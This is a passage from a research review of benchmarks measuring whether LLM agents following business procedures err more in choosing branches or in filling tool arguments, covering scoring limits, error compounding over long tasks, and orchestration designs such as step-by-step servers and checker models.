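| required arguments | the values in the prescribed calls | probably fail | fail |

The trace score is the share of checks that the run passes. It is probably 0% for the refund, a branching error, and 80% for the wrong order number, a parameterisation error. The side-effect score is 100% if the run made exactly the right changes to the records and 0% otherwise, so it is 0% for both errors. The main measure, orchestration accuracy, is the average of the two scores, which is 0% for the branching error and 40% for the parameterisation error.

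Orchestration accuracy therefore can't show which error an agent makes. An agent that escalated the wrong order in every run would score 40%, the same as one that handled 40% of runs perfectly and took the wrong branch in the rest.

The scores for control path and required arguments would be much more informative, but Liu and colleagues do not publish either one for any model. They report the two separately only for a test of the simulator, in which they replayed the correct tool calls without a model. The replays matched the originals on control path in 97.2% of cases and on required arguments in 99.97%. These figures measure the simulator's accuracy, so they do not show which error agents make more often.

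### Workflows written in advance

Liu and colleagues tested each model in two modes. In the first, the model runs in the usual step-by-step loop. In the second, it writes a complete workflow, including the conditions, before it receives any case. Software then runs that workflow on every variant without calling the model again. The table shows the percentage orchestration accuracy for some of the 31 models.

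| Model | Written in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, thinking | 59.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, thinking | 51.8 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.6 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.0 | 59.0 |
| Average of all 31 models | 13.8 | 46.4 |

Most of the gap in average score comes from workflows that did not run. In the written-in-advance mode, 70.7% of variants produced nothing the program could score, compared with 0.5% in the step-by-step mode, and these variants count as zero. Without them, both modes average about 47%, although the workflows that ran probably came from stronger models and easier procedures.

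To see what was wrong with the workflows, the researchers gave eight models a record of how their own workflows had run and let them revise each one up to three times. The models made 641 invalid workflows valid. Of these, 538 (84%) had been readable but had failed a check on the tools' schemas, data types or references. A reference tells one step to use the result of another, as when the escalation takes its order number from the look-up. The other 103 had been unreadable or incorrectly structured.

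Errors in arguments and references often prevent a workflow from running, but these results don't establish that parameterisation errors outnumber branching errors, because a workflow with a wrong condition is still valid. If the shop's workflow refunded every order up to 1,000 instead of 100, it would pass all the checks and not be counted among the 641.

The repaired workflows are also an unusual sample. The eight models wrote 5,200 workflows, and about two thirds of their variants initially produced nothing to score, so the models probably repaired fewer than a fifth of the invalid workflows. Easily fixed faults are likely to be overrepresented among these repairs, such as a missing argument that the error message identifies.

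For the three models whose gains the researchers broke down by source, repairing invalid workflows contributed 4.9 points on average, while improving workflows that were already valid contributed only 0.4. The valid workflows may still have contained wrong conditions, because a model that had misunderstood a condition had little reason to change it. The record showed which path the workflow had taken but not which path was correct.

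Three other experiments support the view that validity was the main obstacle in this mode:

- **Showing the inputs first.** Six models received the concrete case before writing the workflow. Their average accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so not knowing the inputs explains little of the gap.
- **Checking each step.** Six models built the workflow one step at a time, and a program rejected invalid steps. Accuracy rose by 10 points on average, although Qwen3 4B lost 7.
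- **Training on other procedures.** The researchers trained five models on 3,000 other automations, which raised accuracy by 12 points on average. For Qwen3.8 27B, the share of variants with nothing to score fell from 44% to 17%, but accuracy on the rest stayed at about 51%.

Little of this applies to agents that decide step by step. They can copy a value from a result they have already read, so they don't have to specify in advance where it will come from. Their remaining failures could come from wrong values, wrong branches or other mistakes, and the published scores don't separate these causes.

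### Procedures with and without conditions

In the step-by-step mode, agents did better on procedures that contain conditions than on those without. They should have done worse if branching errors caused most of the failures. The table gives average orchestration accuracy across the 31 models.

| Procedures | Number | Written in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| without conditions | 303 | 14.2% | 40.7% |
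| with conditions | 347 | 13.6% | 50.0% |
| one or two tool calls | 234 | 18.8% | 45.2% |
| three to five tool calls | 251 | 14.2% | 47.3% |
| six or more tool calls | 165 | 8.3% | 46.6% |

Conditions themselves are unlikely to make a procedure easier, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A condition can end a case early and leave the agent with fewer calls to get right, while a procedure without conditions may require every step in every case. The groups may also use different tools.

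The written workflows show a similar pattern. Among variants that produced something to score, accuracy was about 51% with conditions and 42% without. When it writes a workflow, the model sets the conditions before it has any data, whereas a step-by-step agent makes each choice as it goes. The difference therefore probably comes from the procedures and test cases rather than from how the agents make decisions.

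Accuracy barely changed with the number of tool calls in the step-by-step mode, but in the other mode it fell by more than half between the shortest and longest procedures. A longer workflow has more arguments and references, and a single invalid one can stop it from running. The share of variants with nothing to score rose from 61% to 82%.

### Failed calls in SOP-Bench

The first version of *SOP-Bench*, from June 2025, counts failures by type. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, now long out of date, on 1,811 tasks from ten procedures. The model completed 27% of tasks correctly in a simple tool-calling loop and 48% in a ReAct loop, in which it writes out its reasoning before each call.

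The count covers two procedures. In content flagging, where the agent decides what to do about a reported post, 79.3% of tool calls failed, and 60.6% of those failures involved parameters. In video classification, 74.8% of calls failed, and 50.6% of those involved incorrect parameters. Parameter problems therefore affected about 48% of all calls in content flagging and 38% in video classification.

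These rates are very high, but like the count of repaired workflows, they can miss branching errors that don't cause a failed call. The content-flagging procedure, for example, ends with a choice of penalty based on several scores, from removing the post to banning the user. An agent that bans a user when it should only remove the post has made a serious branching error, but this may not cause a failed call. The parameter category for content flagging also includes calls made in the wrong sequence, which are not parameterisation errors.

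The other failures are not necessarily branching errors either. When an agent had many more tools than it needed, it chose an incorrect one nearly every time. Some of the unnecessary tools, such as a second program for detecting objects in a video, closely resemble the right ones. Choosing the wrong detector is a mistake in tool selection but not a branching error, because no condition in the procedure determines which detector to use.

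The 2026 version of *SOP-Bench* expanded the benchmark to 2,411 tasks and tested 11 models, all since replaced by newer ones. It reports completion and success rates but doesn't break failures down by type. Claude Opus 4, which had the highest average success rate in both loops, marked at least 99% of the tasks in every procedure as complete, so nearly all its failures were tasks it finished with a wrong result.

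Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 was also tested in the new version, scoring 66% in the simple loop and 65% in ReAct. The model had not changed, so much of the improvement since 2025 must come from changes to the tasks, the tools or the surrounding software. The failures counted in 2025 may have depended as much on the original set-up as on the model.

In the new results, agents averaged 84% on a procedure with 12 decision points and 28% on one with only two. The second procedure was longer, at 4,492 tokens compared with 2,576, and came with 26 tools, 20 of them unnecessary. Removing those 20 raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on it from 21% to 37%. According to the paper, the two procedures differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of branching.

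A closer comparison uses two versions of one procedure for investigating abuse of a referral scheme. The simple version has three tools and three possible outcomes. The complex version has six tools, seven possible outcomes, more conditions and a more complicated scoring system. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent got right.

| Model and loop | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
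| Claude Opus 4, simple loop | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, ReAct | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple loop | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReAct | 69.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ReAct | 52.5 | 8.5 |

The extra conditions made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score collapsed in the ReAct loop but not in the simple one. Sonnet could evidently apply the rules, so its failures in ReAct probably had another cause, such as the answer format the loop required. Llama's score may have collapsed for the same reason, but the benchmark tested Llama only in ReAct. Without the simple loop for comparison, an evaluator could easily have mistaken Sonnet's failures for branching errors.

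### Steps that combine many inputs

Another approach is to ask which steps do the most damage when they go wrong. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced faults into workflows and measured how much the accuracy of the final result fell, using over 100 workflow graphs and more than 15,000 runs. The tasks covered instruction following, maths problems and coding, but no business procedures.

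The last step in a workflow was the most vulnerable, followed by the first. Faults in the middle did less damage because later steps could often correct them. A step's vulnerability had a strong positive correlation with its number of incoming links, but little or no correlation with its number of outgoing links. The paper concludes that "branching alone does not amplify vulnerability".

*Sherlock* uses "branching" in a different sense: a step branches when several later steps use its output, and all of them run. For example, the shop's look-up might send an order's details to both the escalation tool and an accounting log. The agent doesn't choose between paths there, so the finding about outgoing links doesn't show whether agents choose the right path at a decision point.

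The choice of faults also limits the finding. Ro and colleagues replaced a step's output, changed its instructions or removed information from earlier steps. They based the frequency of each fault on an earlier study of agent failures, but excluded control-flow failures, such as repeating a step or not stopping at the right time.

The result for incoming links is relevant to both errors. A step that takes an order number, an amount and an email address from three earlier steps has three places where a wrong value can enter. A decision can also depend on several inputs. The shop's agent needs both the age and the amount of an order to choose between refusing, refunding and escalating, so a mistake in either can make it choose the wrong path. Steps with many inputs deserve extra checking, whether they fill in arguments or choose a path.

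*Sherlock* also measures damage, not frequency, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves. A very vulnerable step can still rarely go wrong. To estimate the total harm from each kind of error, an evaluator would need to multiply its frequency by the average damage it causes.

### Does any ranking hold across studies?

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines the findings of 27 papers on agent failures, covering 19 benchmarks, and sorts the failures into six groups. One group covers tool calls, including both the choice of tool and its parameters. Another covers planning and satisfying several constraints at once. Branching errors have no group of their own and could fall into either of these. For example, an agent that refunds order 5107 instead of escalating it has called the wrong tool and also violated a constraint on refunds.

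Neither of the two relevant statements in the review compares branching errors with parameterisation errors. One is that tool-calling errors are concentrated in parameters and function names, and the other is that planning failures are "more severe" than errors in single calls. The statements are compatible because how often an error occurs doesn't determine how much damage it does.

The first statement describes how tool-calling mistakes are distributed, and the review gives no percentages for it. *ToolScan*, one of the main studies behind that group of mistakes, has seven error categories, including three for arguments and none for branching. An evaluator who uses these categories therefore can't find that branching errors are common, even if they are.

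The evidence for the second statement is a success rate for whole plans rather than single calls. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a plan that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time, though it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Such a rate will usually be much lower than one for single calls, even if each choice is equally reliable.

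Albayaydh and colleagues also found that models have become good at choosing a tool and filling in its parameters when a task needs only one exchange. Performance falls when an agent has to keep track of information over several exchanges or decide whether to call a tool at all. These results don't show how often either error occurs in a procedure with both conditions and arguments. Albayaydh and colleagues describe their review as a narrative synthesis and did not rerun any of the experiments.

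Neither error is consistently more common across these studies, partly because each counting method detects one type more readily than the other. Schema checks and failed calls reveal wrong arguments but miss well-formed calls on the wrong path. SOP-Maze and DMAIC-Bench score the choice of path and find many errors, but neither reports an error rate for tool arguments.

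## How do the two errors change as a procedure gets longer?

Agents complete a smaller share of long procedures than short ones, and in several experiments the completion rate falls more steeply than it would if the error rate per step were constant. None of these experiments reports branching and parameterisation errors separately. Many long procedures fail because the agent stops too soon, which is neither kind of error.

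### What independent errors would predict

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and cannot repair a mistake. The chance that it completes t steps without an error is then pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find H, the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

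H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Halving the error rate per step, from 2% to 1%, doubles the length of procedure that the agent can complete half the time.

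If each step contains one decision and one argument, the chance of getting a step right is p = (1 − b)(1 − a), where b is the rate of branching errors and a is the rate of parameterisation errors. An agent with b = 2% and a = 1% has the same p as an agent with b = 1% and a = 2%, so a graph of success against length is the same for both. The ratio of branching to parameterisation errors stays the same as the procedure gets longer, unless the added steps contain a different mix of decisions and arguments.

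### Three reasons for a fall in success

Success can fall in longer procedures because the agent has more chances to err, because its error rate rises as the procedure goes on, or because earlier errors make new ones more likely. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by comparing the agent's accuracy at one late step, such as step 100, after a fully correct history and after one full of mistakes.

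| Explanation | Error rate after a correct history | Error rate after a history with errors |
|---|---|---|
| more chances only | same as at step 1 | same as at step 1 |
| rate rises with length | higher | equally high |
| errors breed errors | same as at step 1 | higher |

More than one of these can be true at once. The evaluator also has to separate new errors from inherited ones.

When one error makes later errors more likely, the share of error-free runs doesn't fall, because the error rate rises only after the first error. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% per step until its first error and 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it completes 37% of runs without an error, the same as an agent whose rate stays at 1%. But it makes about 2.5 errors per run on average instead of one, which matters when an agent has to notice and repair its mistakes.

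### Adding numbers from a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues tested these explanations on a task with no branches. The model received a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the instructions supplied the plan, the task was closer to filling in arguments than to choosing a path.

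The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so a single mistake counted only once.

When they answered without written reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant error rate would do this only if it got at most about 95.5% of turns right. Qwen3-32B was more accurate than that on the first turn, so its error rate must have risen.

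To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation before turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, the models still did worse than on turn 1, which suggests that a long history lowers accuracy even without errors. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but did worse when the history contained errors.

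Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before they answer, did not show this second effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, deleting older turns from the history also helped. This suits a running total, because the latest turn contains everything the model needs, but deleting the look-up would leave the shop's agent without the order's details.

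A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The result was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, that would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps, one in 2,000 and one in 540. All three models are now old, but the comparison shows that a difference in error rate too small to notice on a short procedure can decide whether an agent finishes a long one.

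For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues offer only a rough estimate, based on other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. Agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. These figures do not establish that the earlier errors caused the later ones, because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it can't find a better approach.

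### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 55,000 generated procedures. The models ranged from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion. Each procedure starts with two numbers and has 5 to 95 steps, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. The model has to return the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

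A single agent with independent errors would do far worse. To succeed on 63% of five-step procedures, it would need to get about 91% of steps right, and at that rate it would complete a 95-step procedure only about once in 6,500 attempts. But an average over different models and tasks does not have to follow this curve, even if each model's errors are independent. Suppose one model gets 99.5% of steps right and another gets 80% right. Their average success rate is 65% over five steps and 31% over 95, because the better model still completes many of the long procedures while the other completes almost none. Averaging over different models and tasks may also help to explain why AgentOrch's step-by-step scores barely changed with the number of tool calls.

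The average therefore cannot show whether the error rate per step rose. The models' outputs are more informative about what went wrong.

Many outputs contained no readable answer. The share with one fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, so missing answers could account for more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy. Models also skipped steps more often. The share of outputs that wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained rose for all 15 models, by 3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and by 54 for Qwen3-4B. But this count relies on labels such as "Step 12", so a model that does a step without labelling it appears to have skipped it. gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer early without showing any intermediate steps.

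Models also lost track of earlier results. Average accuracy fell by 24 points when the procedures used results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one. A model that applies the right operation to the wrong earlier result makes something close to a parameterisation error, although it has not called a tool.

Accuracy was also about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication can produce very large numbers, so the later steps of a long procedure can involve harder calculations than the early ones. An error rate that rises for this reason is weak evidence about a business procedure in which step 50 is no harder than step 5.

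A model that gave a wrong answer almost never gave the right one later. Counting a correct answer anywhere in the output, instead of scoring only the first answer, raised average accuracy by 0.03 points. One output can combine several of these problems. Panda and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the decline.

### Sequences of up to 50 tool calls

The telecoms experiment in *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) used real tool calls. The agent had 100 tools, each reporting one measurement of a mobile network, such as its average speed, for a chosen region. The procedure named between 5 and 50 of these tools, and the agent had to call them in order and summarise the results. The researchers ran each model 30 times at each length.

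| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | near-perfect up to 30 calls, much worse by 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | sharp fall by 20 calls |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | sharp fall by 20 calls, faster than the 9B model |

Independent errors do not produce such a sudden fall. If Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 29 of 30 runs with 30 calls, a constant error rate would give it a success rate of about 95% with 50 calls. The larger Qwen 3.5 model also did worse than the smaller one, so size alone did not prevent failures on long sequences.

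The researchers sort failed runs into five types:

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| wrong tool | calls a tool outside the procedure, gets a tool's name wrong or gives it wrong arguments |
| duplicate tool | repeats a call unnecessarily |
| premature stop | makes the right calls in the right order but stops before the last one |
| wrong order | makes all the right calls in the wrong order |
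| no tool calls | calls nothing |

As the sequences grew, premature stops became the most common failure. Most of these are neither branching nor parameterisation errors. The "wrong tool" type could include both, since it covers calls outside the procedure and wrong arguments.

The experiment could also miss wrong arguments. Its formula counts a run as a success if the agent calls the right number of tools, with the right names, in the right order. An agent that requested all 50 measurements for the wrong region would pass. The researchers classify errors only in runs that fail this test, so they would notice a wrong region only if the agent also departed from the sequence, for example by repeating the call with the correct region. Each tool needed only the region, which never changed, so the agent had little opportunity to confuse one value with another.

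The long sequences had no branches. A shorter test by Garigipati and colleagues did. The agent had to assign an internet address to a device, and its next step depended on whether the device was authorised and already had a fixed address. But every request concerned an authorised device with a fixed address. An agent that always took that branch would have passed, so this test doesn't show how well agents choose between branches either.

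### Do agents drift off the usual path?

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looks for errors that lead to further errors in runs from the Tool Decathlon benchmark. Twenty-two models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, attempted each task three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Comparing the successful and failed runs within each combination holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant.

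These tasks have no written procedure, so Lee infers a usual path, which is the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the set. If the usual tools are "look up", "escalate" and "notify", and the agent uses "look up", "escalate" and "refund", its score is 2/4, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task.

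A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path if the previous call was too, compared with an overall off-path rate of 18.1%. Lee interprets this as drift that reinforces itself. But off-path calls would also cluster if an agent took a harmless detour that needed several calls to one unusual tool. Clustering was almost as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so it often doesn't prevent success.

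Successful and failed runs did not differ significantly in the first half.

| Share of the run completed | Successful runs' lead in score |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Lee concludes that agents usually fail through gradual drift rather than one early wrong turn. But the score could miss an early mistake because it uses only tool names. If the shop's agent looks up order 5170 instead of 5107, its score stays the same until the wrong details lead it to use an unusual tool. This may be why the earlier study of 95 failed runs by cooperating agents placed the original fault a median of 18% of the way through.

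In one of Lee's examples, an agent that had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code, also went wrong early. The failed run matched the successful one for five calls, used a different tool to fetch data on the sixth, and then made 32 more off-path calls. It left the usual path about a sixth of the way through. The average may hide many such cases if they happen at different points.

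Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate is based on existing runs, and a restarted agent might make the same mistake again.

### Do planning and memory failures take over?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by adding steps or joining several tasks together. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Its main tests used GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

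Success fell sharply in all four areas as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, GPT-5 mini's success rate was 93% at the shortest length and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. A constant error rate per step would explain the first drop only if the second set of tasks were about 12 times as long as the first. The longer tasks were short ones joined together, and success dropped steeply after only small increases in length. Joining tasks can also make each step harder, for example if moving one block risks knocking over another.

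The choice of starting tasks also exaggerates the decline for websites and operating systems. The researchers began with tasks that GPT-5 mini had completed successfully in an earlier run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model would have failed some of the tasks on another attempt even at their original length.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become the main types of failure as tasks grow longer. A language model labelled the cause of each failure, and its labels agreed well with a human's on 40 runs. Planning errors were the most common cause for both GPT-5 mini (65% of failures) and Claude (47%). But exceeding the model's memory caused 18% of GPT-5 mini's failures and only 2% of Claude's. Claude's second most common problem, at 33%, was failing to cope with changes or faults in its environment.

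These percentages combine short and long tasks, so they do not show that the mix of failures changes with length. The planning category also covers both errors, since it includes putting steps in the wrong order, leaving out a required step, and choosing the wrong format for a parameter. A memory failure can also lead to either error. For example, an agent may take the wrong branch because it forgot the refund limit, or enter the wrong argument because it forgot the order number.

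HORIZON and Lee examine different failures, so HORIZON's account of early planning mistakes spreading through the rest of the run may not conflict with Lee's gradual drift. Lee's comparison excludes the 65% of model-task combinations in which the model failed all three attempts. If a model always planned a certain task badly, its failures would add to HORIZON's count of planning errors but would not appear in Lee's comparison.

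### Which errors the length experiments can detect

| Study | Forks in the long tasks | Check on inputs | Errors it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | none | yes, through each new total | wrong look-ups and wrong sums, combined |
| Panda and colleagues | none | only through the final value | skipped steps, lost values and wrong sums, combined |
| Garigipati and colleagues | none | no | wrong tool sequences and early stops |
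| Lee | possible, but not identified | no | unusual choices of tool |
| Wang and colleagues (HORIZON) | some | mainly through the outcome | both errors, combined with other failures |

Sinha and colleagues come closest to isolating parameterisation errors, because their task offers no choice of path. Their results suggest that models without thinking handle values less reliably as a task goes on, and that both the length of the history and the mistakes in it contribute. But the task involves keeping a running total, which differs from filling in a tool argument, and earlier mistakes did not affect the thinking models they tested.

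The evidence on branching is weaker still. Three of the five studies have no forks in their long tasks, and the other two do not score forks separately. None compares an agent's choice at a fork on step 5 with its choice at the same fork on step 50.

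## Which errors remain when software handles the branching or checks the inputs?

Both kinds of error remain. A program that chooses the path can still choose the wrong one if the agent gives it a wrong value, and a check on the form of the inputs accepts a well-formed call on the wrong path. Several experiments show roughly what each design fixes, but none includes counts of branching and parameterisation errors before and after the design was introduced.

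Experiments in which software handles the branching or checks the inputs could, in principle, separate branching errors from parameterisation errors. If ordinary code chose every branch correctly, the agent's remaining failures would mostly come from wrong arguments, whereas if software rejected every wrong argument, they would mostly come from branching. Real designs only approximate these conditions.

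### Who chooses the next step?

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for using code to handle the branching because a model draws each choice of next step from a probability distribution, so even a very good model will sometimes choose wrongly. A loop written in code will run the right number of times. At the extreme, a developer can put the whole procedure inside one tool, so that the agent supplies only the starting inputs.

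Most designs leave more to the model. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that has the whole procedure in its prompt with one that gets one step at a time from a program, which reads each tool's result and picks the next step. In *One Step at a Time*, a server supplies the steps, but the agent still evaluates the conditions within them. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adds a second model that checks how far a case has progressed and tells the agent what to do next. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that asks a model to choose each branch.

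| Design | Keeps the place in the procedure | Chooses the branch |
|---|---|---|
| whole procedure in the prompt | agent | agent |
| Balaji and colleagues | program | program, from tool results |
| *One Step at a Time* | server | agent, within each step |
| Kang and colleagues | program | checking model, which advises the agent |
| Dennis and colleagues | program | extra call to the model |

Only the program in *Beyond IVR* takes the choice of branch away from language models altogether.

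### When a program chooses the branch

JourneyBench, the benchmark that Balaji and colleagues released in January 2026, contains 703 conversations about telecoms support, online orders and loan applications. GPT-4o plays the customer. In some conversations, a tool fails or the customer lacks a detail that the agent needs, and the agent should not make the calls that depend on that tool or detail.

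A conversation scores 0 if the agent's sequence of tool calls differs at all from the expected one. Otherwise, its score is the share of arguments that are right. Suppose the shop's look-up takes one argument and its escalation takes three. An agent that refunds order 5107 instead of escalating it scores 0, while one that looks up 5107 but escalates 5170 scores 75%. An average of 87% means that at least 87% of conversations followed the right sequence, but the average alone is not enough to tell whether the missing 13 points came from wrong sequences or wrong arguments.

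The table gives the average scores as percentages. Newer models have long since replaced all four.

| Model | All works, one prompt | All works, program | Tool fails, one prompt | Tool fails, program | Detail missing, one prompt | Detail missing, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 85.7 | 30.9 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.0 | 71.8 | 32.6 | 81.6 | 26.3 | 41.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.4 | 50.4 | 28.5 | 77.6 | 24.0 | 45.3 |
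| Llama 3.3 | 23.7 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 34.5 | 25.6 | 33.2 |

The program helped the two GPT models only when something went wrong. In one example, the tool for verifying a customer failed, and the customer asked about a local outage instead. The agent that had been given the whole procedure checked for an outage, although the procedure required verification first. The other agent could not make that mistake, because the program had not yet given it the outage tool.

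The researchers read low-scoring conversations by hand and described the errors they found, but did not count them. Both agents sometimes invented arguments. For example, a loan applicant gave a credit score of 720, but the agent used 700, the sample value in the tool's description. The agent guided by the program did this less often, so the program affected the agent's arguments as well as its path. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent seeing fewer tools at a time.

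The simulated customer, not the agent, caused some of the remaining failures. It sometimes made up a detail that was supposed to be missing, such as a payment method, and the conversation went further than it should have.

Dennis and colleagues found the opposite effect in April 2026. They ran 200 simulated conversations per design in each of three areas with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often each design failed.

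| Area | Whole procedure in the prompt | Program that asks the model to choose |
|---|---|---|
| travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| video-call support | 0.5% | 9% |
| insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

Here the program tracked the agent's place in the procedure, but a model still chose every branch. If it put an insurance claim in the wrong category at the start, the agent asked the wrong questions and assessed the wrong cover. In this study, a conversation failed if a judge model gave it three or less out of five for following the procedure to an end point, so the percentages are not rates of branching errors. Sonnet 4.5 is also much stronger than the models in JourneyBench and may have needed less help. Even so, a model can still choose the wrong branch when the decision is moved to a separate call.

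### Seeing only one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* reports 15,475 trials, run in July and August 2026, on 13 procedures from SOP-Bench. In one condition, the agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released the next step only after the agent had reported on the current one. The table covers 12 of the procedures and gives the whole-procedure figure first.

| Model | Runs that followed the procedure | Runs on the most common path | Change in accuracy |
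|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | −3.8 points |

The agents became more predictable, but the three larger models became slightly less accurate. Ministral's gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

The clearest benefit of releasing one step at a time was that agents skipped less of the work. On a procedure for verifying businesses, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that had called fewer than half of the required tools. Releasing one step at a time reduced this share to between 0% and 8%.

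However, a run only has to call half of the expected tools, in any order and with any arguments, to count as having "followed the procedure". If it has to call all of them, the result reverses for GLM (87% to 84%) and Kimi (89% to 83%).

The largest losses came on procedures with many branches. Average accuracy, counting only correct answers from runs that followed the procedure, fell by 22 points on video classification and by 14 on the complex version of the referral-abuse procedure. The paper attributes these losses to the agent being unable to look ahead. In a customer service pilot, the instructions had the agent check for escalation before checking whether the problem was already resolved, so it matched the wrong outcome. Reversing the two checks cut the pilot's loss from 14 points to 4.

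These losses are probably branching errors, since the agent still had to apply the conditions but now had less context. But the study did not check arguments, and the step-by-step instructions were also shorter and included extra advice, such as how to treat an empty tool result. The design also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial.

### A second model that tracks the case

PolicyGuide, from August 2026, lets the agent see the whole policy and adds a second model to check its progress. Before the agent replies to a customer, the checking model reads the conversation, follows a graph of the policy to the first step the agent has not completed, and tells the agent to do it. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph for the next check. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software blocks the call and gets advice from the checking model, but an immediate second attempt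 goes through.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts and the share of policy rules that require steps in a certain order.

| Area | Agent alone | With PolicyGuide | Rules that depend on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| airline | 46% | 62% | 2 of 43 |
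| retail | 60% | 61% | 1 of 28 |
| telecoms | 19% | 61% | 27 of 50 |

The improvement was by far the largest in telecoms, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, have the customer try a repair and then check whether it worked. On a smaller set of 40 telecoms tasks, putting the graph in the agent's prompt raised success only from 25% to 32.5%. Success was 35% with a checker that had the original policy text but no graph, and 67.5% with a checker that had the graph. A better description of the branches was therefore not enough unless something outside the agent tracked which step it had reached.

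The agent made 160 attempts at those 40 tasks with PolicyGuide, and 18 ended in the wrong outcome. In ten of these, the checker made a branching error by sending the customer to a human colleague when the policy allowed a repair. In the other eight, the agent said it needed to transfer the customer but never called the transfer tool.

None of these 18 failures involved wrong arguments, but GPT-5.4 might not have got the arguments right by itself. The checker's instructions require it to give the exact arguments for any call that changes a record. PolicyGuide therefore helps with both kinds of error, so its results cannot be credited to better branching alone. Another 52 attempts reached the right outcome but broke the required procedure, and the researchers did not determine why. Conversations also took more than five times as long.

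### What checks on the inputs can catch

A schema check catches a missing amount but accepts order number 5170 when the correct number is 5107. The *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes a component that examines each call before it runs, and its design shows which faults take more than a schema to catch.

| Fault | How the software handles it |
|---|---|
| nonexistent tool, missing or unknown argument, wrong type | fixed rules |
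| date or currency in the wrong format | automatic conversion |
| invented value, unsuitable tool, unmet precondition | judgement by a language model |

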